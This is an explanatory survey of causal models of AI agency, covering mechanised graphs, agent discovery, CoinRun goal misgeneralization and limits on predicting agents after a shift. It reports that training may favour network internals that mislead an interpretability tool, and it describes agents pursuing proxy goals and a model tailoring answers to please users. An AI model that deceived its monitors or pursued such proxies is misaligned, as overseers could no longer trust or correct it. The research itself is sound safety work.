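*Reasoning about Causality in Games* (Hammond, Fox and colleagues, 2023) supplies the missing variable. It calls the nodes of the original diagram object-level variables and gives each node $V$ a new parent, its mechanism variable $\tilde V$. The value of $\tilde V$ is the rule that determines $V$ from its other parents. The mechanism of a decision node is the agent's decision rule. Other mechanisms might describe how slippery a floor is, or how a human rater scores answers.

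The mechanised graph has three kinds of edge:

- Object-level edges, such as $V \to W$, are the arrows of the original diagram.
- Functional edges, such as $\tilde V \to V$, connect each rule to the variable it governs.
- Mechanism edges, such as $\tilde V \to \tilde W$, connect one rule to another.

Mechanism edges are the important addition. *Characterising Interventions in Causal Games* (2024) explains that they run into decision rules because agents choose their rules based on how the rest of the game works, including other agents' rules. Physical mechanisms don't respond this way. For example, air temperature depends on altitude by the same law in a flat country and a mountainous one. Causal modellers usually assume that all mechanisms are independent like this, which lets them change one function without changing the others. Hammond and colleagues point out that games break this assumption,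 because changing one rule can lead an agent to adopt a different decision rule.

A mechanised model therefore needs an account of how agents choose. Hammond and colleagues use a "rationality relation", which lists the decision rules an agent might adopt for each setting of the other mechanisms. The list can be limited to optimal rules, or it can include slightly suboptimal rules or even rules that minimise utility. The formalism can thus represent a badly trained policy, although the theorems below about finding agents assume optimal policies.

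Like a mechanism variable, the reward parameter $\Theta_t$ in the tampering model is a node that represents a rule. However, the agent's actions can change $\Theta_t$ during an episode, whereas a mechanism variable's value is set before the episode begins.

### The mouse and the cheese

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) explains mechanised graphs using the example of a mouse that starts in the middle of three squares in a row. Its decision $D$ is whether to go left or right. Because the floor is icy, its final position $X$ matches its choice with probability $p = 0.75$ and is the opposite square otherwise. The cheese is in the right-hand square with probability $q = 0.9$ and in the left-hand square otherwise. The utility $U$ is 1 if the mouse gets the cheese and 0 if it doesn't. The object-level graph is $D \to X \to U$.

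If the mouse goes right, it can get the cheese by reaching the right-hand square when the cheese is there, or by slipping left when the cheese is on the left:

$$0.75 \times 0.9 + 0.25 \times 0.1 = 0.70$$

The same calculation for going left gives 0.30. The table repeats it for other values of $p$ and $q$.

| $p$ | $q$ | Value of going right | Value of going left | Best rule |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
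| 0.75 | 0.9 | 0.70 | 0.30 | Right |
| 0.75 | 0.1 | 0.30 | 0.70 | Left |
| 0.25 | 0.9 | 0.30 | 0.70 | Left |
| 0.25 | 0.1 | 0.70 | 0.30 | Right |

In general, going right beats going left by $(2p-1)(2q-1)$, so the best rule flips whenever $p$ or $q$ alone crosses 0.5.

The mechanised graph has three more nodes. $\tilde D$ is the mouse's decision rule, $\tilde X$ holds the value of $p$, and $\tilde U$ holds the value of $q$. Lowering $q$ from 0.9 to 0.1 while keeping $p$ fixed changes the best rule from right to left, so the graph has an edge $\tilde U \to \tilde D$. Lowering $p$ alone does the same, so there is also an edge $\tilde X \to \tilde D$. No edges lead into $\tilde X$ or $\tilde U$, because the ice and the cheese don't adapt to the mouse.

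These edges seem to run backwards, from the consequences of an action to the rule behind it. Kenton and colleagues show how they arise from ordinary causation when a decision is repeated. In their example, an algorithm chooses a slot machine, sees the payout and then chooses again. The payout rule affects the first payout, which affects the decision rule for the second round. If we leave the first choice and payout out of the graph, we get a direct edge from the payout rule to the later decision rule. We can then merge the two rounds' copies of each mechanism into one node. Setting the merged node means setting both copies, and observing it means observing the later one.

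### Before or after the agent chooses its rule

"Set $q$ to 0.1" can describe two different experiments. If a researcher moves the cheese in every episode, the mouse learns about the change, starts going left and gets the cheese 70 percent of the time. If the researcher instead moves the cheese in a single episode, after the mouse has finished learning, the mouse still goes right and has a 30 percent chance of getting the cheese.

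Hammond and colleagues call the change in every episode a pre-policy intervention and the surprise change a post-policy intervention. A pre-policy intervention sets a mechanism variable, so its effects can reach the decision rule along the mechanism edges. A post-policy intervention acts at the object level and leaves the decision rule unchanged. By this classification, retraining a network in a new environment is a pre-policy intervention, and deploying a frozen network there is a post-policy one.

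The effect of the change depends on whether the agent knows about it when it chooses its rule. Hammond and colleagues show this with the example of a worker who is equally likely to be hard-working or lazy. The worker gains 5 from getting a job, while getting a university degree loses a hard worker 1 and a lazy worker 2. The firm's hiring program is told only whether the worker has a degree. The firm gains 3 from hiring a hard worker, loses 2 from hiring a lazy one and loses 1 from rejecting a hard worker.

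In one equilibrium, where each side's rule is a best response to the other's, lazy workers skip university and hard workers attend half the time. The program hires every graduate and 80 percent of the rest. Now suppose a lottery sends half of all workers to university, whatever their temperament. If the hiring program keeps its old rule, the average worker ends up with 3.75. If the program can adapt to the lottery, it has no reason to treat graduates differently, and its best rule is to hire everyone. The average worker then gets 4.25. (The original game has other equilibria too, so a question about it may have a set of answers instead of one.)

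Confusing the two levels can make a diagram misleading. Kenton and colleagues discuss an earlier model by Eric Langlois and Tom Everitt, who studied an agent whose decisions a human can override and drew its policy as an ordinary decision node with an information link from the override. A reader could conclude that the agent sees each override before it acts. In the mechanised graph, the edge instead runs from the override mechanism to the decision rule. The agent may have learned how overrides generally work, but it doesn't observe whether one is about to happen.

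### Terminal edges

The mouse's decision rule responds to both the ice and the cheese, although the mouse wants only the cheese. To separate ends from means, Kenton and colleagues change the rules of a variable's children so that they ignore the variable, which cuts it off from its consequences. They then check whether the agent still adapts to it. The agent has to know about the change, so this is a pre-policy intervention.

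A mechanism edge $\tilde W \to \tilde V$ is terminal if it meets two conditions:

- $\tilde V$ still responds to $\tilde W$ when $W$ no longer affects its children. This shows that $W$ matters for its own sake.
- $\tilde V$ stops responding to $\tilde W$ when $V$ no longer affects its children. This shows that $V$ adapts because of what it brings about.

To test whether $\tilde X \to \tilde D$ is terminal, suppose the mouse gets cheese with probability one half wherever it ends up. The mouse then has no reason to change its rule when $p$ changes, so the edge is not terminal.

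The edge from the cheese mechanism meets the first condition because $U$ has no children to cut off. It also meets the second. If the floor were so slippery that the mouse's final position was random whatever it chose, left and right would be equally good for every value of $q$, and the decision rule would stop responding to the cheese. The edge $\tilde U \to \tilde D$ is therefore terminal.

### Finding decisions and utilities by experiment

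So far the modeller has already known that the mouse was the agent and the cheese was its goal. Kenton and colleagues give three algorithms that could work this out from experiments or translate between the two kinds of diagram.

Algorithm 1 builds the mechanised graph. To test for an edge from $W$ to $V$, it holds every other variable fixed and compares the distribution of $V$ under different values of $W$. If the distribution changes for at least one setting of the other variables, it adds the edge. After testing every pair, the algorithm checks that each object-level variable has exactly one mechanism parent, then applies the two conditions above to find the terminal edges.

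Algorithm 2 turns the mechanised graph into a game graph, which is an influence diagram with one or more agents. For each terminal edge $\tilde W \to \tilde V$, it labels $V$ a decision and $W$ a utility. All other variables become chance nodes. If terminal edges connect several decisions and utilities, the algorithm assigns them to the same agent. In the mouse example, it labels $D$ a decision, $U$ a utility and $X$ a chance node. If there are no terminal edges, as in a chain of purely physical causes, it finds no agents.

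Algorithm 3 works in the opposite direction, adding a mechanism to every node of a game graph and using d-separation to find which mechanisms matter to each decision rule. It draws the edge $\tilde V \to \tilde D$ if an extra parent attached to $V$ would be d-connected to the agent's utilities downstream of $D$, given $D$ and what the agent observes. It marks the edge as terminal if $V$ is one of that agent's utilities and a directed path runs from $D$ to $V$ without passing through another of that agent's utilities.

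The experiments would take a lot of computation. To measure a decision rule, the experimenter has to watch many episodes after learning has settled. For a neural network, every new setting of a mechanism could mean another training run. In the comments under zac_kenton's forum post *Discovering Agents* (2022), which summarises the paper, Kenton estimates that the running time grows with the square of the number of variables, in line with the number of pairs to test. As the paper states the algorithm, each pair may also require trying every combination of values for the other variables, and the number of combinations grows exponentially. Everitt replies there that the work's main value is conceptual, and that whether practical algorithms exist is "almost irrelevant".

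The experimenter also has to decide what it means to set a mechanism. In *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs*, MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli (2023) consider two agents that run identical source code. An experimenter could change what one copy's code compiles into without affecting the other copy, or change how the code compiles everywhere, which affects both and adds an edge between their policies. The same question arises for AI systems, since developers can run many copies of one set of weights.

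### What the correctness theorem assumes

Kenton and colleagues prove that Algorithm 1 followed by Algorithm 2 recovers the true game graph, with every decision, utility and agent correctly labelled, if five assumptions hold:

1. **Agents are separable.** Tracing the paths from each agent's decisions to its own utilities divides the decisions and utilities into disconnected groups, one per agent. Each group contains at least one decision and one utility.
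2. **Agents are optimal.** After any change to the mechanisms, every agent maximises its expected utility in every situation it could face.
3. **Agents break ties consistently.** An agent ranks its decision rules in a fixed order and picks the highest-ranked of those that are equally good, so it never switches without a reason.
4. **Only decisions adapt for a purpose.** No other kind of variable has a mechanism with an incoming terminal edge.
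5. **Experimenters can install any rule.** Interventions can make a variable depend on its parents through any deterministic function.

The proof shows what the assumptions are for. If a decision $D$ has a directed path to a utility $U$, assumption 5 lets the experimenter make each variable on the path copy the one before, so that $U = D$. Assumption 2 implies that the agent then chooses 1. If the experimenter reverses the rule for $U$, the agent switches to 0, so there must be an edge from $\tilde U$ to $\tilde D$. If the experimenter cuts $D$ off from its effects, all decision rules become equally good, and by assumption 3 the agent doesn't switch. The edge is therefore terminal. Assumption 4 ensures that only decisions pass this test. Assumption 1 guarantees that the path exists and that the algorithm assigns each decision to the right agent. If two agents share one utility, for example,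 the algorithm wrongly treats them as a single agent.

Two further theorems concern translation between the two kinds of graph. Under the same assumptions, converting a game graph into a mechanised graph and back returns the original. Converting a mechanised graph into a game graph and back returns the original only if every mechanism with an incoming edge also has an incoming terminal edge. Otherwise, the mechanised graph can contain dependencies between rules that a game graph cannot show.

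Algorithm 2 can find a decision under weaker assumptions than the full theorem requires, if we accept that it may also label some other variables as decisions. The model must include the utility, or a variable on a causal path to it, and that variable must matter enough to shape the agent's behaviour. Some interventions must also change the agent's best policy, and the agent must be able to respond to them.

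Kenton and colleagues consider assumption 1 the most restrictive and the others more benign. For trained networks, though, assumption 2 looks at least as demanding, because it covers situations that never arise in training. If every worker in the job market were hard-working, a decision rule could assign any action to lazy workers without lowering anyone's expected payoff. That rule would still be a best response in the ordinary sense, but it could violate assumption 2. A network that earns full reward in training but pursues the wrong goal in other situations does violate it, so the theorem doesn't cover the case that matters most for learned goals.

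### Why a frozen policy generally isn't an agent

The algorithms depend on Kenton and colleagues' definition of an agent as a system that would change its policy if its actions affected the world differently. A firm that charges the most profitable price is an agent because it would choose another price if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price. A rock may happen to be the right size to block a pipe, but it wouldn't be larger if the pipe were wider, so it isn't an agent.

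Laurent Orseau and colleagues had earlier defined an agent as a system whose behaviour can be described more briefly in terms of an objective. Kenton and colleagues object that the behaviour of a system with only one binary choice is too simple to compress. They add that the definition depends only on what the system actually does, so the rock could count as an agent.

"Discovering Agents" defines an agent as a system that would adapt its behavior if its actions affected the world differently. A thermostat turns on a heater when a room is cold. If someone changed the heater so that it cooled the room, the thermostat wouldn't adapt, so it isn't an agent by itself. But designers who knew about the change would have built a different thermostat, so the thermostat together with its design process is an agent.

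Kenton and colleagues apply the same reasoning to reinforcement learning. The training process is an agent because it would have produced a different policy in a different environment. The resulting policy generally isn't an agent, because its weights are frozen and it doesn't adapt when the effects of its actions change. If we train a mouse-like policy with $q = 0.9$, freeze it and then move the cheese, the policy keeps going right and gets the cheese 30 percent of the time.

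This seems awkward for safety research, which is usually most concerned with the deployed policy. Kenton and colleagues consider it an insight that simple agents get much of their goal-directedness from the process that created them. Ryan Carey objected in the forum discussion that the definition works only once someone has decided what counts as a policy. Carey asked whether a spinal reflex counts as one, and doubted that such questions have objectively right answers.

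Everitt replied that evolution under other conditions would have given humans other reflexes. A reflex can therefore be traced to a decision by evolution, much as a thermostat's agency comes from its designers. On how to divide the variables, Everitt pointed to the slot-machine derivation, which gets the mechanisms from the structure of a repeated game. That helps when the repetitions are obvious, but someone still has to say what counts as a repetition of the same decision. Everitt also suggested the term "proper agents" for systems that, like humans, adapt without anyone redesigning or retraining them.

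Language models make that distinction harder to apply. In *Agency from a causal perspective*, MacDermott, Fox and colleagues treat adaptation as a matter of degree and say it can happen on different timescales. A person who feels cold puts on a coat, while a species may evolve thicker fur. They add that people can teach language models some things in the prompt, without changing the weights.

Suppose a network with frozen weights is told in its prompt that the cheese has moved, and it now goes left instead of right. If the modeller treats the prompt as an observation, the decision rule was always "go where the prompt places the cheese". If the modeller treats the prompt as occurring before the decision problem begins, the decision rule has changed from right to left. The same network therefore counts as an agent in one causal model and not in the other.

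*Math for AI safety* describes a theorem about an agent that learns which local change to its environment is in force and responds with a policy. Suppose the agent's regret, or shortfall against the best policy, never exceeds $\delta$. Then, for almost all influence diagrams that meet certain regularity conditions, its responses determine an approximate causal model of everything in the environment that matters to its utility. The model's error shrinks to zero if the agent always responds perfectly. A frozen policy that adapted this well to many such changes would have to contain a good deal of causal knowledge.

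An agent's boundary can also extend beyond a single system and its training. In *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency*, Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond (2026) ask when several simpler agents form a collective agent with goals that none of them has individually. Their answer depends on whether it makes sense to view the group's joint behaviour as rational and goal-directed.

### Why the network's internals are the decision

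Ward and colleagues apply mechanised graphs to a network trained on human feedback. Their diagram has separate nodes for the network's internals (its weights and activations), its behaviour and the feedback:

$$\text{internals} \to \text{behaviour} \to \text{feedback}$$

The behaviour seems like the natural choice for the decision. To check this, Ward and colleagues add mechanism nodes. They draw an edge from one mechanism to another if changing the first and then retraining the system would change the second, with all other mechanisms held fixed.

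If human raters began to reward different answers, training would produce different internals (weights and activations), so the diagram has an edge from the raters' feedback rule to the mechanism for the internals. No edge enters the mechanism for behaviour, because a given set of weights and activations produces the same output whatever the raters prefer. A decision's mechanism must have an incoming edge, so of these two variables, only the internals can be the decision.

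This answer depends on which variables the modeller includes. If the diagram had no node for the internals, the mechanism for behaviour would cover everything that training changes, and behaviour would become the decision.

The choice affects the analysis of incentives. Suppose the human also uses an interpretability tool, which examines the network's internals, to decide what feedback to give. This adds the path

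$$\text{internals} \to \text{interpretation} \to \text{feedback}$$

When the decision node represents the internals, the graph admits a control incentive on the interpretation, so training may favour internals that mislead the tool. The analysis would miss this risk if the node represented behaviour instead, because no path would run from the decision to the interpretation.

### What the edge leaves open about the learned goal

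The edge from the feedback rule to the internals means that different feedback would have produced a different network. It doesn't show which goal the network learned. If the raters rewarded accurate answers, the network could have learned to aim for accuracy, for the raters' approval or for a confident tone. The edge would be there in all three cases, as long as retraining with different feedback changed the weights.

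The mouse example shows the same gap. Suppose training with $q = 0.9$ produces the rule "always go right". That rule fits a mouse that wants cheese and a mouse that likes the right-hand square equally well. Retraining with $q = 0.1$ produces "always go left", which fits a mouse that wants cheese or one that likes the left-hand square. The terminal edge from the cheese to the decision rule exists either way because the training process selects for cheese. So when Algorithm 2 labels the cheese as the utility, it identifies the goal of the training process, which may differ from the trained policy's goal.

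MacDermott and colleagues suggest defining an agent's goal by the changes in mechanisms that it adapts to. For a trained policy, the relevant changes would be those it adapts to without retraining. Their example is a language model that adjusts its answers to each user's political leanings, and they say its goal might be to please the user or to get more reward. To tell these apart, an experimenter would need a situation in which pleasing the user no longer earned reward. If a policy doesn't adapt once training ends, the experimenter can only put it in a changed environment and watch what it does.

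## Modelling goal misgeneralization as a shift between training and deployment

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, 2022) put trained game-playing agents into changed environments and reported the first cases of goal misgeneralization in deep reinforcement learning. Later work describes this change causally and examines how much of the agent's new behaviour an observer could have predicted.

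### The CoinRun experiment

CoinRun is a video game with randomly generated levels. The agent starts on the left and has to get past enemies and obstacles. It earns a reward of 10 for reaching a coin and no reward for anything else. In training, Langosco and colleagues always put the coin at the far right of the level, next to the end wall. In the test levels, they put it in a random reachable place. The trained agent still skilfully reached the end of the level, but it generally ignored the coin.

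The researchers then trained more agents, placing the coin randomly in some of the training levels. Randomizing its position in just 2 percent of levels greatly reduced the failure, and doing so in more levels reduced it further. They also estimated how often an agent that couldn't see the coin would run into it by accident. Even agents trained only with the coin at the end of the level reached it slightly more often than that, so the coin still had some influence on them.

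The agent's learned goal could be described as "reach the end of the level", "move right" or "move to the wall", because in training the end of the level was always the furthest point to the right and always had a wall. To separate these descriptions, the researchers built levels with an end wall that the agent could pass through. The agent ran through the wall in all 114 cases where it reached it, which suggests that it had learned to move right rather than to move to the wall.

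The training method also uses a critic, which estimates how much reward is still to come. The critic's estimates were much higher at the end of a level than elsewhere, and a visible coin did not discernibly change them. When the wall was passable, the estimate peaked just before the agent reached it. The critic's outputs therefore fit "move to the wall", while the policy it helped train fits "move right". An experimenter who looked only at the critic would have attributed the wrong goal to the policy.

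### Two behavioural definitions

Langosco and colleagues define goal misgeneralization by comparing two explanations of an agent's behaviour. One treats the system as an "agent" pursuing some reward function $R$. The other treats it as a "device", a fixed rule $d$ with no purpose. Let $\tau$ be a record of what the system did, and let $\eta$ give the prior probability of each reward function or rule:

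$$p_{\text{agt}}(\tau) = \sum_R p_{\text{agt}}(\tau \mid R)\,\eta_{\text{agt}}(R) \qquad p_{\text{dev}}(\tau) = \sum_d p_{\text{dev}}(\tau \mid d)\,\eta_{\text{dev}}(d)$$

A policy misgeneralizes its goal if it earns low reward in the test environment and $p_{\text{agt}}(\tau)$ is on average greater than $p_{\text{dev}}(\tau)$. This definition was tested in a small gridworld where the only possible goals were to reach a particular square. One policy kept walking to the goal's old position, and its estimated probability of being an agent was above 0.99. Another had memorised a route and got stuck when it started from a different square, and its estimated probability was 0.07. In larger environments, the sums needed for these estimates soon become impossible to compute, and it is hard to choose a sensible prior over goals.

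Shah and colleagues use a definition that needs neither priors nor reinforcement learning. They call a model capable of a task in some setting if a little tuning would make it do the task well there. Its behaviour is consistent with a goal if it already does that task well without tuning. Goal misgeneralization then occurs when, in the test setting,

- the model is capable of the intended task,
- its behaviour is not consistent with the intended goal, and
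- its behaviour is consistent with some other goal.

The first condition adds to the earlier definition. If an agent could not have reached the coin even with some tuning, Shah and colleagues would call its failure one of capability. Their definition also covers language models that learn from a prompt. They gave Gopher, a 280-billion-parameter model, ten worked examples in which the model had to ask for the values of two unknown variables to evaluate an expression. When they asked it to evaluate 6 + 2, it asked "What's 6?" before giving the answer. Its behaviour fitted the goal of asking at least one question first.

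### The shift as one changed mechanism

Neither definition specifies what changed between training and testing, but a causal diagram can. In CoinRun, the layout of a level determines where the level ends and where the coin is:

$$\text{End} \leftarrow \text{Layout} \to \text{Coin}$$

The agent sees the level and chooses where to go, and its reward depends on whether it reaches the coin. In training, the coin was always at the end of the level. In the test, its position was random. This change is a soft intervention on one mechanism, the rule that sets the coin's position. The rules for the layout, the end of the level and the reward stayed the same.

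Suppose we number the positions in each level from left to right. The two candidate goals then predict:

| Level | End | Coin | An agent seeking the coin heads for | An agent seeking the end heads for |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Training, level 1 | 40 | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| Training, level 2 | 55 | 55 | 55 | 55 |
| New coin rule, level 1 | 40 | 12 | 12 | 40 |
| New coin rule, level 2 | 55 | 31 | 31 | 55 |

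A million more training levels would not separate the two goals, because every one would look like the first two rows. The new coin rule separates them, but it can't separate "move right" from "move to the wall". That required a change to how the wall worked. Each change of mechanism can distinguish only goals that lead to different behaviour under that change, so the goal we attribute to an agent depends on which changes someone has tried.

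The timing of the change matters too, as in the mouse and cheese example. Moving the coin after training is a post-policy intervention, while moving it in 2 percent of the training levels is a pre-policy one. Agents trained with and without the pre-policy change behave differently, which is evidence for a mechanism edge from the coin's rule to the agent's decision rule. Only the post-policy test showed that the original agent wasn't following the coin.

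*Planning under Distribution Shifts with Causal POMDPs* (Ceriscioli and Mohan, 2026) uses the same representation for planning. If a delivery rover moves from a mild city to a harsher place, its planner can treat the change as an unknown intervention on friction or visibility and try to infer which it was. But knowing a variable's probabilities before and after a shift doesn't always tell us what changed. Suppose a fair coin starts to land heads three quarters of the time. Something may be turning half the tails into heads, or it may be turning every tail into a head and half the heads into tails. Both give 75 percent heads, but they imply different things about how a given toss would have landed without the change.

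### When revealing levels are rare

The CoinRun result raises the question of how many training levels must distinguish the two goals. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts et al., 2025) compares a true goal $R$ with a proxy goal $\tilde R$. A level is non-distinguishing if every policy optimal for $\tilde R$ is also optimal for $R$. A level is $C$-distinguishing if some policy optimal for $\tilde R$ falls short of the best possible return on $R$ by more than $C$. A proxy-distinguishing shift increases the share of $C$-distinguishing levels from $p_{\text{train}}$ in training to $p_{\text{deploy}}$ in deployment, and all other levels are non-distinguishing.

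They then prove that ordinary training can fail under such a shift. The proof assumes that returns are scaled to lie between 0 and 1 and that training may stop at any policy whose average return is within $\varepsilon$ of the best. If $p_{\text{train}} \le \varepsilon$, training may stop at a policy that is optimal for the proxy in deployment but falls more than $p_{\text{deploy}}\,C$ short on the true goal.

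A policy pursuing the proxy loses nothing on non-distinguishing levels and at most 1 on each of the others, so its average loss in training is at most $p_{\text{train}}$. For example, suppose the coin is away from the end in 2 percent of training levels, and an agent always misses it there but succeeds in all the other levels. Its average return is 0.98. A training run that stops once average return exceeds 0.95 could produce this agent as easily as one that collects every coin. If every deployment level has a misplaced coin that the agent misses, its return falls to 0.

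Abdel Sadek and colleagues propose minimising the worst-case expected regret instead. An adversary picks the levels on which the current policy falls furthest short of the best possible return, and the policy then trains on those levels. Because the policy can see which level it is in, it can in principle achieve zero regret on every level. A policy within $\varepsilon$ of this ideal has a regret of at most $\varepsilon$ on each level, and therefore under any mix of levels in deployment.

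Experiments in three maze tasks tested the idea. In one, a mouse learned to find cheese that was usually in the top-left corner. With standard training on randomly drawn levels, the mouse kept going to the corner unless the cheese was elsewhere in about 10 percent of training levels. A task with keys and chests had a similar threshold, while a task with cheese on a dish needed only about 1 percent. The 2 percent that worked in CoinRun therefore does not apply to every task.

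In the corner task, every version of the adversarial method generalized correctly at 1 percent. The best version edited levels as well as selecting them, and was given the exact best return for each one. It was robust in all three tasks at every positive share tested, down to 1 level in 100,000. But when the same version had to estimate the best return from past play, it did worse than standard training in the keys and chests task. Chests were scarce in the revealing levels, so the agent rarely earned a high return there by chance, and the adversary underestimated how far the agent fell short of the best return.

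The method assumes that developers can train the agent in distinguishing levels once the adversary finds them, and that the reward is correct in those levels. The second assumption is hard to satisfy because these levels are unusual situations, where a written reward function is most likely to be wrong. If it is wrong there, the method would train the agent thoroughly on a wrong objective.

### A causal definition

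*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* uses causal influence diagrams to state the problem. It treats an agent as a map from shifts to policies. A frozen policy is the special case where every shift leads to the same policy. An agent is robustly capable on a set of shifts, with respect to a utility function, if its policy is optimal for that utility under every shift in the set.

The training environment is ambiguous between two utilities, $U$ and $\tilde U$, if both have the same optimal policies under all the training conditions. An agent trained on $U$ misgeneralizes its goal under new conditions if

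1. it is robustly capable with respect to $U$ in training, and
2. in the new conditions it is robustly capable with respect to some other $\tilde U$, while its policies are "very suboptimal" for $U$.

The paper then proves an impossibility result. Suppose training is ambiguous between $U$ and $\tilde U$, and under some new shift every policy optimal for $\tilde U$ is very bad for $U$. Then a training method that may output any agent that behaves optimally in training may output one that misgeneralizes. The proof uses an agent that pursues $\tilde U$ perfectly under all conditions. Because the training environment is ambiguous, this agent is also optimal for $U$ in training, so the method may output it.

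The result doesn't establish how likely training is to produce such an agent. That depends on which solutions the training method favours, and Langosco and colleagues expect it to favour goals that are simpler to learn or that provide more frequent feedback. In one of their mazes, an agent learned to reach a yellow diagonal line and then had to choose between a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem 89 percent of the time, so colour mattered more than shape, even though nothing in the training data favoured either.

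### What a robust agent must have learned

*Robust agents learn causal world models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) proves the theorem mentioned earlier, which links low regret under many shifts to an approximate causal model. The agent is told about each shift and has to respond without retraining, like a doctor who moves to a ward where the patients have already received some treatment. The shifts include every "local" intervention, which sets or transforms a variable without regard to the others, and every random mixture of these.

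The proof extracts the agent's causal knowledge from the points at which its decisions change. For example, suppose an agent guesses whether $Y$ is 0 or 1 and scores 1 if it is right. We don't know the probability $p$ that $Y = 1$. Now suppose an intervention forces $Y$ to 0 with probability $q$ and otherwise leaves it alone, so that the chance of $Y = 1$ becomes $(1 - q)p$. If an optimal agent switches its guess from 1 to 0 at $q = 0.375$, then

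$$(1 - 0.375)\,p = 0.5 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 0.8$$

An observer who asks enough questions of this kind can reconstruct the causal model, but may miss weak causal links if the agent is only nearly optimal.

The theorem assumes that the agent's utility is given and fixed, so it can't show whether training instilled the right goal. Richens and Everitt also prove that a correct causal model is enough to find the best policy for any utility defined on its variables. An agent could therefore use the same model to collect coins or to reach the end of the level. An agent that pursued the wrong goal under every shift would also need a good causal model, but the theorem guarantees only that the model covers what matters for that goal. For example, an agent that only wants to reach the end of the level wouldn't need to learn how the game places its coins.

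The original theorem excludes tasks like CoinRun, where the agent's actions change the state that later determines its reward. According to *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (2026), Ceriscioli and Mohan extended the theorem in 2025 to sequential tasks where actions affect the environment. These results assume that the agent knows which environment or task it faces. The CoinRun agent received no notice that the coin had moved, beyond what it could see on the screen.

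### Predicting an agent after a shift

In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) consider an observer who has seen how an AI behaves in training and wants to predict what it will do after a shift. They assume that a structural causal model, the AI's "world model", can represent how it makes decisions, but they make no claim about what is physically inside the AI. They also assume that the AI chooses the decision with the highest expected utility in its world model, and that the AI is "grounded", meaning that this model gives the correct probabilities for the effects of each decision in the training environment.

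For two decisions $d_1$ and $d_0$ and a shift $\sigma$, the preference gap is the difference between their expected utilities in the AI's world model $\widehat{\mathcal M}$:

$$\Delta_{d_1 > d_0} = \mathbb{E}_{\widehat{\mathcal M}}[Y \mid \text{do}(\sigma, d_1)] - \mathbb{E}_{\widehat{\mathcal M}}[Y \mid \text{do}(\sigma, d_0)]$$

The observer doesn't know $\widehat{\mathcal M}$, so computes the smallest gap that any world model consistent with the data allows. If this gap is positive, the AI will not choose $d_0$. Bellot and colleagues call an AI weakly predictable if the observer can rule out at least one decision, and strongly predictable if the observer can rule out all but one.

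In their example, a medical AI chooses between two treatments. $Y = 1$ means a healthy outcome, and $Z$ is the patient's blood pressure, coded as 0 or 1. The training data give these probabilities:

| | $Z=1$, healthy | $Z=1$, unhealthy | $Z=0$, healthy | $Z=0$, unhealthy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Treatment 0 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| Treatment 1 | 0.4 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.4 |

Treatment 1 is better in training, with 60 percent of patients healthy against 40 percent. The hospital now wants to use the AI for patients who take a second drug that fixes $Z$ at 1. To find the smallest gap in favour of treatment 1, divide the patients into two groups:

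- For 40 percent of patients, $Z$ would have been 1 anyway. The drug changes nothing for them, so treatment 1 makes all of them healthy and treatment 0 makes half of them healthy.
- For the other 60 percent, $Z$ would have been 0. The data don't show how they respond when $Z$ is 1. In the worst case for treatment 1, it helps none of them and treatment 0 helps them all.

Treatment 1 then makes 0.4 of all patients healthy and treatment 0 makes 0.2 + 0.6 = 0.8 of them healthy, so the gap is

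$$0.4 - 0.8 = -0.4$$

In the best case for treatment 1, its figure is 1.0 and treatment 0's is 0.2, so the smallest gap in favour of treatment 0 is −0.8. Since neither treatment's smallest gap is positive, the observer can't rule out either treatment. Bellot and colleagues give two complete world models that fit the table exactly but differ on which treatment is better.

Prediction is easier when the new conditions were already common in training. Suppose 90 percent of patients had $Z = 1$ without the drug, and treatment 1 made all of them healthy while treatment 0 left two thirds unhealthy. The smallest possible gap would be 0.9 + 0.6 − 1 = 0.5, so the observer could rule out treatment 0. The observer can also narrow the range by watching an AI that is grounded in several environments. If the AI knows only that something about $Z$ has changed but not how, Bellot and colleagues prove that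 the observer cannot use its training behaviour to rule out any choice.

We can apply the same reasoning to CoinRun if we treat the choice between the coin and the end of the level as a single decision. Levels with a misplaced coin never occurred in the original training, so the smallest gap in favour of the coin is −1, the lowest possible value. If 2 percent of levels had a misplaced coin, the smallest gap could be no higher than 0.02 + 0.02 − 1 = −0.96, which is almost as uninformative. Yet in practice, misplacing the coin in 2 percent of levels fixed most of the problem. The bounds cover every world model that fits the data, including many that no real training method would produce, so a poor bound doesn't mean the agent will misbehave.

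The medical AI's utility is exactly the quantity its designers measured, so any uncertainty about its choice comes from its beliefs. This makes it harder to infer a goal from a failure after a shift. A CoinRun agent might want the coin's reward but have a world model in which that reward arrives at the end of the level. It would run past the coin just like an agent that wanted to reach the end. The definitions above would classify both as goal misgeneralization, because they look only at behaviour. (Whether either agent intended to get the coin is a separate question, with its own test.)

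### When the agent has a proxy of its own

Bellot and colleagues also consider an AI that has adopted an internal proxy, $Y^*$, which differs from the measured outcome $Y$. The medical AI might have its own standard for a healthy patient, for example. An observer who knew nothing about the link between $Y^*$ and $Y$ could predict nothing. They therefore assume that when the measured outcome is healthy, the AI's proxy also counts it as healthy with probability at least $\alpha$. The smallest gap in favour of treatment 1 then satisfies

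$$\Delta_{d_1 > d_0} \ge \alpha\, P_{d_1}(Z = 1, Y = 1) - 1$$

The bound for treatment 0 has the same form, with $P_{d_0}$ in place of $P_{d_1}$. The results are:

| Assumption about the AI's utility | Smallest gap for treatment 1 | Smallest gap for treatment 0 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| It is the measured outcome | −0.4 | −0.8 |
| It is a proxy with $\alpha = 0.9$ | −0.64 | −0.82 |
| It is a proxy with $\alpha = 0$ | −1 | −1 |

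For treatment 1 at $\alpha = 0.9$, the calculation is 0.9 × 0.4 − 1 = −0.64. Setting $\alpha = 1$ gives −0.6 rather than the −0.4 in the first row, because the assumption restricts the proxy only when the measured outcome is healthy. The AI could still count every unhealthy patient as healthy.

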